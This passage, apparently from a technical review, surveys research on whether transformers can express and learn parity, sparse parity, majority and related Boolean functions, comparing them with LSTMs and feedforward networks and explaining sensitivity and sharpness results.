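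LSTMs easily learned the full parity, which transformers struggled even to fit. But on the sparse parity, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs reached 100 percent accuracy on the training strings and stayed near 50 percent, or chance, on the validation strings. The team also used GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and plain recurrent networks with tanh activations, and reported the same overfitting on sparse parity for recurrent models as a group.

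They then flipped between 5 and 20 percent of the training labels and left the validation labels correct. With 10 percent noise, 3,000 of the 30,000 training labels are wrong, and a network can fit them all only by memorizing exceptions. The transformers' training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, which is 90 percent in this example, and their validation accuracy settled at 100 percent. In some runs they began to memorize the wrong labels much later. The recurrent networks memorized all the training labels and again scored at chance on the validation strings.

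| Target | String length | Flipped labels | Transformers on validation strings | LSTMs on validation strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 40 | None | Fail to generalize | Generalize well |
| Parity of 4 bits | 40 | 5–20% | 100% | About 50% |
| Majority of 5 bits | 50–200 | 10–30% | Near 100% | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
| A single bit | 100–700 | 10–30% | Near 100% | Good on shorter strings, below 75% on longer ones |
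| Random functions of 5 bits (10 datasets) | 50 | 10% | 100% on every dataset | Below 75% |

A further experiment combined both kinds of parity in one dataset of 15,000 strings of length 30. The label was the parity of the whole string if the first bit was 1, and the parity of 4 bits if it was 0. LSTMs fitted all the training data but generalized only on the full-parity half. Transformers generalized only on the sparse-parity half and did not fit the other half at all, so their training accuracy stopped at about 75 percent.

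The transformers' advantage has limits. With 40 bits, they learned the parity of 4 bits from as few as 2,500 examples in under 10,000 steps, but with 1,000 examples they overfitted in every run. An exhaustive search would need only 30 examples. At n = 50 and k = 3, they learned every possible function despite 10 percent noise. At n = 100 and k = 5, where there are about 820 times as many subsets to search as for 4 bits out of 40, Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to generalize well. Altabaa and colleagues later found sparse parity fragile at 64 or more bits. LSTMs could learn the parity of 4 bits out of 20, but on longer strings they failed even with learnable position vectors or stronger regularization (penalties that discourage overfitting).

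Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain these results and that they do not know why LSTMs overfit, although the LSTMs that overfitted learned functions much more sensitive than the target. The tasks may suit different architectures. A machine that reads from left to right needs only two states for full parity, but for sparse parity it must also keep track of its position in the string. A transformer receives the position with each symbol.

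When inputs are noisy, a simpler function can predict the label better than the true function does. Suppose the label is the AND of three bits, and each bit flips with probability 0.25 after the label is computed but before the learner sees it. Even when the learner sees three ones, the chance that all three were originally ones is only 0.75³, or 42 percent, so the best guess is always 0. This constant function is optimal on the noisy data but wrong on clean data when all three bits are 1.

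For parity and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the true function is also the best predictor on noisy inputs. Transformers learned these functions from noisy inputs in *Trapped by simplicity*, by Peters and colleagues. With 2,000 examples of sparse majorities and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. On random sparse functions, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but typically failed on clean ones. Their success on parity and majority is therefore poor evidence that transformers can learn sparse functions from noisy inputs in general.

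### Comparison with feedforward networks

Feedforward networks can also learn sparse parities, and when the relevant positions are the same in every example, they can ignore the rest by setting a few weights to zero. Attention has a clearer advantage when the relevant positions change between examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) study such a task in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. The input is n vectors with d random entries each, plus a list of k positions, and the correct output is the average of the vectors at those positions.

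They proved that gradient descent finds the solution for a one-layer transformer whose width is on the order of d + k log n. The theorem of Edelman and colleagues does not cover whether training finds the solution. Starting from zero weights, training changes only two numbers that matter. One multiplies the output, and the other is the score C from the formula above, which rises until each listed position has a weight of 1/k. In their experiment with n = 200, k = 3 and d = 5, the loss converged to zero.

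A feedforward network needs at least n · d units in its first layer to approximate the same task, or 1,000 in this example. With fewer units, some change to the input has no effect on the first layer, yet any part of the input could matter for some list of positions. The proof covers every activation function and any number of later layers. However, it shows only that a narrower network's error is at least about 0.0017 in the experiment's settings, while a network that always outputs zeros has an expected squared error of 1.67. The theorem therefore rules out only near-perfect solutions for narrower networks.

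The positive result also depends on favorable conditions. The analysis assumes unlimited training data and merges the query and key matrices into one. The encoding of the list already matches the position vectors it refers to. The network must learn to use this match, but it does not have to discover which positions matter, which is the hard part of learning sparse parity.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers and feedforward networks on parities of half the bits in the string. These functions are not sparse, and their normalized sensitivity is about 0.5, the same as for a typical random function. The transformers were less affected by noisy labels but had trouble with longer strings, even with a lot of data. The feedforward networks improved steadily with more examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization, so the opposite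 trends are more reliable than any conclusion about which architecture is better.

Paren also found that more data can hurt a transformer. Results got worse when he doubled the width and the number of training steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000. The larger networks were learning more slowly rather than overfitting, since their accuracy on the training set was low too. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. More examples make the right function easier to identify, as the statistical theory predicts, but training can take longer to find it.

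### When the relevant bits move

In the fixed-length experiments, a transformer can learn a fixed set of positions to attend to. Bhattamishra and colleagues prevented this by inserting a meaningless third symbol at random places, which shifts the relevant bits along the string. The transformers' advantage mostly vanished. Both architectures did well on sparse parities up to a length of about 40 and on sparse majorities up to about 100, but failed on longer strings. The researchers list this as evidence against their hypothesis, since the functions still depend on only a few bits.

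Transformers do much better when the input marks the relevant bits. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, placed a marker token before every bit. A few of the markers came from a special set, and the task was to compute the parity of the bits that followed them. The team trained transformers on strings of 20 to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 500. Networks trained on strings with at most 8 relevant bits were nearly perfect up to 500 tokens. Across their synthetic tasks, generalization to longer strings improved steadily as the number of relevant inputs fell.

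Ordinary training on short strings never includes position 400. In this experiment, Golowich and colleagues therefore split each training string in two and gave each part randomly chosen position numbers from the longer range, so that training included large numbers and large gaps.

They also proved a theorem for an idealized form of attention that scores whole groups of k positions at once. If k stays fixed as the strings grow, a model that does well on short strings also does well on long ones. The relevant positions must lie within a fixed distance of one another, which they acknowledge is often not true in real tasks. They show that giving related tokens the same position number can relax this condition. Even then, the guarantee is loose. In one natural case, it bounds the error on strings of length M by the error on strings of length L times L² · M³, a factor of about 300 billion when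 L is 50 and M is 500. The theorem is therefore informative only if the model can fit the task almost exactly.

Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniformly random weights almost surely fails to compute a sparse parity (the parity of any fixed number of bits at fixed positions) once the string is long enough. The same holds for FIRST but not for the majority of several bits. Trained transformers still learn FIRST at moderate lengths, so the theorem can't be used to predict how long a string has to be before training fails.

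## PARITY: what transformers can express and what training finds

PARITY is easier than sparse parity in one respect, because every bit matters and a learner does not have to search for the relevant ones. Yet transformers struggled even to fit it at 40 bits, while LSTMs learned it easily. One possible reason is that no setting of a transformer's weights computes PARITY. Since 2019, theorists have proved this for some idealized transformers and disproved it for others closer to those used in practice.

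### Limits for hard and soft attention

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The stronger one applies to transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. For any such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads, one can fix a small fraction of the bits in a long enough string so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is right on exactly half of the strings that contain the fixed bits.

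The proof works upward from the first layer. The score a head gives a position depends on the bit there. If a position would get a very high score with a bit of 1, fixing its bit at 1 keeps the head from attending to any position that cannot reach the same score. Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing a small share of the bits can limit every head in the layer to a bounded number of positions. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a few bits, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

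This result holds for weights of any size and for any activation function. It does not cover tasks in which a few bits can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention transformer can check whether a string consists only of ones, because a single head can attend to a 0 if the string contains one.

Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker, a 1/n limit on the effect of a single flip in transformers without layer normalization. Two neighboring strings that need opposite answers therefore get almost the same output, and the network's confidence in either answer approaches 50 percent as strings get longer. The theorem does not limit accuracy, because a network that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1 percent is still right. Hahn pointed out that proving limits on accuracy as strong as those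 for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### A two-layer construction, step by step

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer with two layers and two heads per layer that computes PARITY with perfect accuracy at every length. For example, the string 1100010 has seven bits, of which k = 3 are ones, and a start token at position 0 brings the number of positions to n = 8.

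The initial vector at each position i encodes its symbol, the fraction i/n, and a sign that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. In the first layer, one head gives every position the same weight, so its average contains the share of ones, k/n = 3/8, and the share of start tokens, 1/n = 1/8.

The feedforward network at each position then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

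which equals 1/n at position i = k and 0 everywhere else. In the example, position 3 now holds 1/8 and the other positions hold 0. The bit at position 3 is a 0, but this makes no difference, because the construction uses the positions only as a ruler for the count.

The second layer finds out whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives odd positions a score of c and even positions a score of −c, and the other head does the reverse. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first's. With c = 1, the first head puts a weight of 0.220 on position 3 and the second puts 0.030 on it, so the result is (0.220 − 0.030)/8 ≈ 0.024. It is positive, so the number of ones is odd. When n is even, the general formula is

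s = 2 · tanh(c) / n² if k is odd, and −2 · tanh(c) / n² if k is even

When n is odd, the formula is more complicated but the sign is still correct.

The size of s shows how a perfect score is compatible with Hahn's limit. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 50.6 percent in the example and about 50.00004 percent for a string of 999 bits. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it classified all of them correctly.

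Layer normalization can restore the confidence. An added layer produces a vector whose entries are s, −s and zeros, and normalization rescales it to a fixed size no matter how small s is. This works at every length only if the constant ε in the normalization formula is zero. With a positive ε, as in standard software, confidence improves but still declines with length. Later papers sometimes credit layer normalization with making PARITY possible for transformers, but Chiang and Cholak's network gives the right answers without it.

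### Weaker assumptions and the minimum depth

The fraction i/n is a less realistic part of the construction because it depends on the length of the whole string, which is not available to a language model that reads from left to right. Several later constructions avoid it. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, used position vectors that do not depend on the length. Yang and colleagues, in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), used no position vectors, only a start token. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga then found a version with softmax attention and no layer normalization that also works when each position has access only to earlier ones.

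| Construction | Layers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Position vectors that contain i/n |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Access to all positions from every position, and position vectors with no known limit on their growth |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard attention and layer normalization with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Position vectors that grow polynomially with the position |

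(The hard attention in the two-layer network of Yang and colleagues must be a kind that averages over tied positions, since Hahn's theorem rules out the kind that picks one.)

The four-layer network also uses the position whose number equals the count of ones, but it must find that position without i/n. The first layer splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved pieces, each padded so that it has at least one 1 but not too many. The next three layers compute the parity of all the pieces in parallel, with separate heads for each piece. For a piece with k ones, the first of these layers computes a number that depends on 1/k, and the second amplifies it. In the third, the attention score peaks at position k, where it exceeds every other score by at least order n⁶. Nearly all the attention weight therefore goes to position k, which lets the head retrieve the parity of k. The feedforward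 network then combines the parities of the pieces.

Unlike in the two-layer construction, the signal does not fade on long strings. This is compatible with Hahn's 1/n limit because the constants in that limit depend on the size of the position vectors, which here grow quickly with the length. One entry is the tenth power of the position, so it reaches 10²⁰ at position 100. The construction therefore shows what softmax attention can compute in principle, but ordinary training is unlikely to find anything like it.

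Kozachinskiy and colleagues also used average sensitivity to prove that one layer is never enough. In a one-layer transformer, the answer depends on the heads at the last position, and each head outputs a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights. Once the last bit is fixed, each term depends only on the bit at its own position, so both sums are linear in the bits. The rest of the computation uses a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degree does not grow with n.

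Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that, on average, at most about √n of the n possible flips change the sign of a bounded-degree polynomial, up to a power of log n. A flip can change the network's answer only if it changes one of these signs. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer therefore grows no faster than about √n, while that of PARITY is n. MAJORITY, which one layer can compute, has an average sensitivity close to this limit.

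The theorem holds even with unlimited precision, any position vectors and any fixed number of heads. Together with Chiang and Cholak's construction, it shows that two layers are the minimum. But it applies only to a single network of fixed size that must work at every length. If the length is fixed, one layer can average the bits, and a feedforward network with roughly n hidden units can map the n + 1 possible averages to alternating answers, so expressivity is not the obstacle in experiments on short strings of one length.

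### Training on final answers

Before these constructions existed, experiments had already shown that recurrent networks learn PARITY more easily than transformers do. Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal compared the two architectures in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). According to Hahn and Rofin, the recurrent networks fitted PARITY easily and remained correct on longer strings, while transformers had persistent difficulty. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found the same contrast in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs solved PARITY, but transformers stayed close to chance.

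Chiang and Cholak trained networks with the same number of layers and heads as the hand-built solution and the same position vectors, including i/n. These networks still failed to learn PARITY, as did networks with many other settings.

One weight in the hand-built network shows why the solution is hard to find. It should equal 1, so that the first layer computes k/n. For a string with 50 ones, a weight of 1.02 puts the mark at position 51 instead of position 50, and the answer is wrong. At 1.04 the mark is at position 52, and the answer is right again. The errors occur at different weights for different numbers of ones, so the loss rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, and its slope gives little indication of where the solution is. Hahn and Rofin later proved that every transformer that computes PARITY is fragile to small weight changes on long strings.

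FIRST has a milder problem with a simple remedy. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on FIRST with strings of 10 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000, where they did hardly better than guessing. The attention score needed to isolate a position grows with log n, so they multiplied all attention scores by log n. The networks then reached perfect accuracy on the long strings at every training length tried. The same change improved English-to-Vietnamese translation of long sentences by models trained on short ones. It helps when a network has to single out one position, but PARITY depends on every position.

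### Conflicting results on short strings

A more recent experiment suggests the difficulty is even greater. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on a range of tasks, with strings of 8 to 256 bits for the Boolean ones. The networks had four layers, four heads, a width of 256 and rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle set by their position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between positions. For every length, they used training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds each. Every run took 2,048 steps with 256 examples per step.

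On PARITY with 8-bit strings and 65,536 examples, the five networks got between 49.7 and 59.1 percent of the training examples right. There are only 256 strings of length 8, so each appeared once per step on average, and a lookup table with 256 entries would have been enough. The networks also had ample capacity for the rule, since each feedforward block had 1,024 hidden units and the one-layer solution needs about eight. They failed to fit the training data, so the problem was not generalization. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimization.

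Networks trained with the same design solved MAJORITY even at 256 bits. The team counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one network closed 90 percent of the gap between the best constant answer and a perfect score. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256 bits, using three network sizes and nine ways of representing position. Some of these networks solved MAJORITY at every length tested, but none of the 27 combinations did so for PARITY.

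Some networks learned sparse parities of two or three bits at every length, but at each length of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded. When the input specified the two or three positions, so that the relevant bits changed between examples, the networks failed to learn the task. The function still depended on very few bits of the string, so low sensitivity alone did not make it learnable.

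The failure at 8 bits conflicts with the results of Hahn and Rofin, who trained transformers that learned PARITY at lengths from 4 to 30. There are about 1.07 billion 30-bit strings, and each network saw at most 10.24 million examples during training, or less than 1 percent of that number. A network could not have succeeded at that length by memorizing answers.

Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge, so their results do not directly show how reliable the training was, but their statistics allow a rough estimate. They trained ten networks at each of 27 lengths, or 270 in total. For PARITY, they report a correlation of 0.88 between string length and the networks' fragility to small weight changes, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷². Together, these figures imply about 220 networks. If this estimate is right, about four in five PARITY runs converged. The corresponding figures for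 MAJORITY imply about 270 networks, which suggests that all of those runs converged.

| | Chiang and Cholak | Hahn and Rofin | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads, width | 2, 2, 16 | 2, 2, 128 | 4, 4, 256 |
| Position encoding | Fixed, with i/n | Learned vector for each position | Rotary |
| Access to other positions | All | All | Earlier ones only |
| Training steps | Many settings tried | 10,000 | 2,048 |
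| Examples per step | Many settings tried | 1,024 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001, held constant |
| Runs included | All | Converged runs only | All |
| Result on PARITY | Not learned | Learned at 4 to 30 bits | 49.7–59.1% on training examples at 8 bits |

These experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but training time is a strong candidate. In Hahn and Rofin's runs on 25-bit inputs, the loss suddenly dropped to zero, so a run that stops before the drop looks like a complete failure. Their networks also saw about 20 times as many examples as those of Altabaa and colleagues.

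The learning rate may matter as well. Altabaa and colleagues used a rate more than three times as high as Hahn and Rofin's and kept it constant throughout training. If only a narrow range of weights works, large steps can jump over it. The effect of position encoding is harder to judge, because none of the nine alternatives that Altabaa and colleagues tried gives each position its own freely learned vector, as Hahn and Rofin's encoding does. A useful test would start from Hahn and Rofin's settings, change one of these choices at a time, and report every run.

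Transformers can therefore learn PARITY on short strings of a fixed length, given enough steps and suitable settings, so the claim that they cannot learn it needs qualification. The evidence indicates that training on final answers alone is unreliable even on short strings, and it has not worked at 40 bits or more in any of these experiments. Hahn and Rofin describe training on PARITY as infeasible at the longer lengths they used for other functions. Transformers also failed to carry the rule over from short strings to much longer ones, whereas recurrent networks do this easily.

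### Writing down the running parity

The picture changes if the network writes intermediate steps and training supplies the correct ones. For PARITY, the natural steps are the parities of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. If t_i is the parity of the first i bits, then

t_0 = 0, and t_i = 1 if x_i ≠ t_(i−1), otherwise 0

For the string 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer. Each step depends on only two symbols, the next bit of the string and the parity just written. This replaces one function with a sensitivity of n with n functions that each have a sensitivity of 2. The transformer can then compute parity as an LSTM does, using the written symbols in place of the LSTM's internal state.

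Hahn and Rofin trained transformers in this way, with one stack of layers to read the string and another to write the steps. These had a width of 32, compared with 128 in their experiments without steps. They studied the trained networks on strings of up to about 300 bits, ten times the longest used in the experiments without steps, and found little of the fragility that comes with computing PARITY at once.

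Training on intermediate steps also makes PARITY easier to learn, regardless of architecture. Each string comes with n labels instead of one, and the labels reveal an algorithm that the network would otherwise have to find. So the success of this training does not show that a transformer would learn to produce these steps if training rewarded only the final answer.

Errors can also build up when the network has to rely on its own steps. During training it usually sees the correct previous parity, a method called teacher forcing, but in use it sees what it has just written. One wrong step reverses all the later ones until another error reverses them back. If each step is wrong independently with probability e, the final answer is right with probability

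½ + ½ · (1 − 2e)^n

For 300 bits, the final answer is right only 77 percent of the time when the error rate per step is 0.1 percent, and 97 percent of the time when it is 0.01 percent.

Two papers from 2024 proved that intermediate steps help training. Both consider the parity of a hidden set of bits, so the network must also learn which bits matter. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that without intermediate labels, any finite-precision gradient-based method needs many steps to train a one-layer transformer on this task. When the loss includes the intermediate parities and training uses teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough. The transformer can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if additional data are used to check its intermediate results. Their numerical experiments supported the analysis.

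In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues studied the number of training examples instead. They proved that a transformer can learn parity from polynomially many examples with intermediate steps, but needs exponentially many without them, even when it is large enough to represent the function. The exponential number comes from the difficulty of finding the hidden bits. In their experiments, training with steps also produced sparse attention, in which each step draws on few positions. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), Yu Huang and colleagues proved similar guarantees for strings longer than those in training.

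More detailed labels can also help on tasks unrelated to parity. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether a particular connection appeared in a list of connections between points. Networks trained only on the final answer failed to learn this simple lookup. When the researchers also labelled every item in the list as a match or not, and put the question before the list, networks of the same size solved it at five of the six lengths tested. Because they made both changes together, the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the order.

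## Why sensitive functions are hard to reach in a transformer's parameter space

The hand-built PARITY networks show that suitable weights exist, but training has to reach them in small steps from a random starting point. Hahn and Rofin proved that the weight settings for highly sensitive functions are isolated in parameter space. On long strings, almost any small change to such a network's weights makes it compute a far less sensitive function.

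### How averaging limits sensitivity

If a first-layer attention head weights all n positions equally, flipping one input bit changes the head's average by an amount of order 1/n. To compute PARITY, the network must switch its output from one answer to the other after that flip, so some later part of the network has to magnify the difference about n times.

A head can also put nearly all its weight on one bit, so that flipping that bit has its full effect on the head's output. But the weights add up to 1, so the other bits then get almost no weight. Hahn and Rofin therefore add up the effects of flipping each of the n bits separately. In the first layer, this total is at most of order log n for nearly every string, however large the attention scores are. The exceptions make up at most a fraction H/n² of all strings, where H is the number of heads.

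Because earlier limits of this type had to hold for every string, they grew exponentially with the size of the scores. For example, suppose a head detects ones by giving each 1 a score of log n and each 0 a score of −log n. On the string of all zeros, changing any bit to a 1 draws nearly all the attention to that bit, so every flip has a large effect. On a typical string, about half the bits are already ones, so adding another has little effect. The new result excludes a few unusual strings, so it doesn't depend on first-layer scores. It therefore allows for FIRST, which needs a first-layer score that grows with log n.

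In later layers, the scores can depend on the whole string, so their size matters again. Large weights in those layers can magnify the effect of a flip, and so can layer normalization.

### What a sensitive output requires

Layer normalization multiplies the differences between the entries of a vector by 1/√(variance + ε). In each layer, Hahn and Rofin take the largest multiplier at any position and add 1 for technical reasons. The product of these numbers over all layers is Blowup(x). Their first main result, Corollary 5, relates it to the average sensitivity of the function f that the transformer computes:

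C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

E is the average over all strings of length n, and log is the natural logarithm. C measures the size of the weights. It grows exponentially with the key and query matrices above the first layer and polynomially with the other weights. For long strings, H/n is negligible, so a sensitive function requires large weights, a large blowup or both.

The square root appears because the blowup could be largest on exactly those neighboring strings where a flip matters most, and allowing for this worst case gives a limit on sensitivity of order √(n log n). If the blowup were the same on every string, the total effect of order log n would limit the sensitivity to order log n.

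| Function | Average sensitivity | as(f)/√(n log n) at n = 100 | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | 4.7 | 33 |
| MAJORITY | about √(2n/π) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

How the requirement changes with string length matters more than its individual values. For PARITY, it grows sevenfold when the strings become a hundred times longer, so the weights or the blowup must eventually grow too. The requirement for MAJORITY and FIRST shrinks as the strings get longer.

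The inequality excludes nothing at the string lengths researchers use in experiments. By the definitions in the proof, C is at least 3,750 for any transformer and the squared blowup is at least 1. PARITY therefore satisfies the inequality automatically on strings of up to about 270 million bits, so any evidence about short strings has to come from measurements.

Corollary 5 is also consistent with PARITY networks without layer normalization, such as the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues, because C grows with the size of the position vectors.

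Average sensitivity separates PARITY from MAJORITY in a way that expressivity does not. Any formal model that can nest one majority vote inside another can compute PARITY, because the number of ones in a string is odd exactly when most of the ones satisfy an inner condition, that more than half of all the ones appear at or before their position. With three ones, the second and third satisfy the inner condition, which is a majority. With four, the third and fourth satisfy it, which is only half. Each vote has an average sensitivity of order √n, and Hahn and Rofin point out that nesting the votes multiplies their sensitivities to give order n.

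### Why small changes destroy a large blowup

The second main result, Theorem 6, concerns sharpness, which is how much the output changes when the weights do. Let T_θ(x) be the output of a transformer with weights θ, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hahn and Rofin add a random vector Δ of length ρ to the weights, leaving the position vectors alone, and average the squared change in the output over all strings and all directions of Δ:

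S(ρ, n) = E[(T_(θ+Δ)(x) − T_θ(x))²]

For a transformer with L layers and a width of d > 12L, they proved that

lim(ρ→0) lim inf(n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf(n→∞) as(T_θ)/(2n) − L · exp(−Ω(d))

The last term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. If the outputs are exactly −1 or 1, the 2 in the denominator disappears, and the lower bound for PARITY is almost 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. On long enough strings, then, any change to the weights, however small, does about as much damage on average as replacing every output with 0.

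The proof starts from the fact that layer normalization produces a large blowup only when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. In d dimensions, such vectors lie in a thin tube around the line where all entries are equal, and the tube's volume is proportional to the (d − 1)th power of its radius. In a model of width 128, a blowup ten times as large requires a tube with a tenth of the radius, whose volume is 10^127 times smaller. A random change to the biases (the constants that the feedforward network adds) will almost certainly push the vector out of the tube.

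The changed network therefore has only a moderate blowup. By the reasoning behind Corollary 5, its sensitivity is at most of order n^(1/2 + 6L/d), up to a logarithmic factor. The condition d > 12L keeps the exponent below 1. For the paper's example, LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is 0.55.

The final step shows that the changed network must give different answers. A function whose average sensitivity is a fixed fraction of n has substantial weight on products of many bits. A function with much lower average sensitivity has almost no weight on those products, so the two must disagree on many strings.

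The theorem fixes the size of the change to the weights first and then lets the strings grow. At any single length, a small enough change barely affects the output, but a network that has learned PARITY with a slight error in its weights will break down at some greater length. The theorem therefore better explains why transformers fail to generalize PARITY to longer strings than why they fail to learn it at 8 or 40 bits.

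For FIRST and MAJORITY, as(f)/n goes to zero and Theorem 6 sets no lower limit on sharpness, but this does not prove that they have flat minima. Suppose a network computes MAJORITY by comparing the share of ones with a threshold, and a change in its weights moves the threshold from 50 to 50.1 percent. No answer changes on strings of 101 bits, but about 8 percent of the answers change at 10,001 bits and 48 percent at 1,000,001 bits. MAJORITY therefore also becomes fragile, but at much greater lengths than PARITY, for which an error of 0.1 percentage points in the share of ones is a miscount by one at 1,000 bits and reverses every answer.

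Neither main result covers recurrent or feedforward networks. Hahn and Rofin speculate that the fragility arises because a transformer computes everything in parallel in a fixed number of layers, and that an LSTM would avoid it by taking one step per symbol. Fully explaining the contrast would require a proof that LSTMs' solutions to PARITY are robust.

### Sharpness in trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness in two-layer transformers that had learned one of four functions on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each network's weights and recorded the mean squared change in its output. One of the functions, MEAN, returns the average of the bits and has an average sensitivity of only 1/n, where n is the string length.

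| Function | Average sensitivity | Change in sharpness per additional bit |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | 0.05 |
| MAJORITY | order √n | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.00006 |
| MEAN | 1/n | −0.00002 (not significant) |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for PARITY as for MAJORITY, and PARITY's sharpness was close to 1 by 30 bits. This matches the lower limit in Theorem 6, although the experiment used fixed-size noise on short strings and the theorem is about infinitely long ones. The ranking of the functions is better evidence for the theory than the match to the value 1.

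For longer strings, the team reduced the width to 4 to save computation, far below the 25 that the theorem requires for two layers. They could not train comparable networks on PARITY at these lengths. Sharpness increased with length for MAJORITY, as expected from the shifted-threshold example, but changed little for FIRST and MEAN.

A second experiment tested the tradeoff that Corollary 5 predicts between the size of the weights and the logarithm of the blowup, which arises because C grows exponentially with some of the weights. The researchers varied the learning rate and the weight decay (a part of training that pulls weights toward zero) to get networks with many combinations of the two. For all the functions, networks with smaller weights had larger blowups. At 5 bits, PARITY behaved like the other functions. At 10, 15 and 20 bits, a PARITY network needed larger weights for the same blowup,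 and this requirement grew with length. The other functions showed no visible dependence on length. The pattern appears on strings far too short for Corollary 5 to guarantee it, which suggests that the mechanism is real and the constants in the proof are much too loose.

The researchers also tracked training on PARITY with 25-bit inputs, averaging over 39 runs that converged. When the loss fell to zero, sharpness rose dramatically and the blowup rose slightly but abruptly. In runs with weight decay, the weights then shrank and the blowup grew exponentially, as expected from the tradeoff, while sharpness changed little. Without weight decay, the networks ended up less sharp, but even after 100,000 steps they were much sharper than networks that had learned the less sensitive functions.

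These curves show that training ends in a steep minimum, but not that the steepness delayed training. The theorems can't settle this question because they describe only the loss around a solution, not how training reaches it. Hahn and Rofin list this among the limitations of their work, along with the restriction to encoders and to functions with a single output.

### Partial data and intermediate steps

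The theory also suggests why transformers fill gaps in their training data with low-sensitivity functions. Hahn and Rofin show that Theorem 6 remains true, on average over random training sets, when sharpness is measured on the training strings alone, even if no two of those strings are neighbors. On long inputs, a flat minimum of the training loss therefore has limited sensitivity on all strings, including those outside the training set. Gradient descent will thus tend to find low-sensitivity functions if it tends to find flat minima, which other researchers have argued but this theory does not prove.

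To test this, the team generated ten random functions on 10-bit strings. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and used each trained network to label all 1,024. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was greatest with the smallest training sets, which constrain the function least.

The team then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the original labels and some with the completed ones. The networks that learned the completed functions were less sharp. Since both groups had the same amount of data, the difference must come from the functions. The experiment cannot test the theory's claims about long strings because it used only 10-bit ones, but it links sensitivity and sharpness for functions that transformers themselves produced.

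Writing intermediate steps removes the conditions for a sharp minimum. Theorem 7 extends the running-parity argument to any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of states. If a transformer writes down the state after every symbol, the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the string's length. Theorem 6 then gives no positive lower limit on sharpness, which is consistent with the low sharpness the team measured in networks trained to write the running parity.

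### From the average to the full sensitivity profile

Kövér, Hahn and colleagues replace average sensitivity with the sensitivity profile. Their main result concerns strings with sensitivity 0, where no single bit flip changes the answer. They require a transformer's output to be at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0, where ξ is a positive margin that stays the same at every string length. This rules out networks like the two-layer PARITY construction without layer normalization, whose margin shrinks toward zero as strings get longer.

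Their Theorem 4.5 assumes layer normalization with ε = 0 and weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, the resulting transformer has at least

n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n. More generally, it has at least n^((d−1)/(2L) − 4)/(k + 1) strings with a sensitivity of at most n − k.

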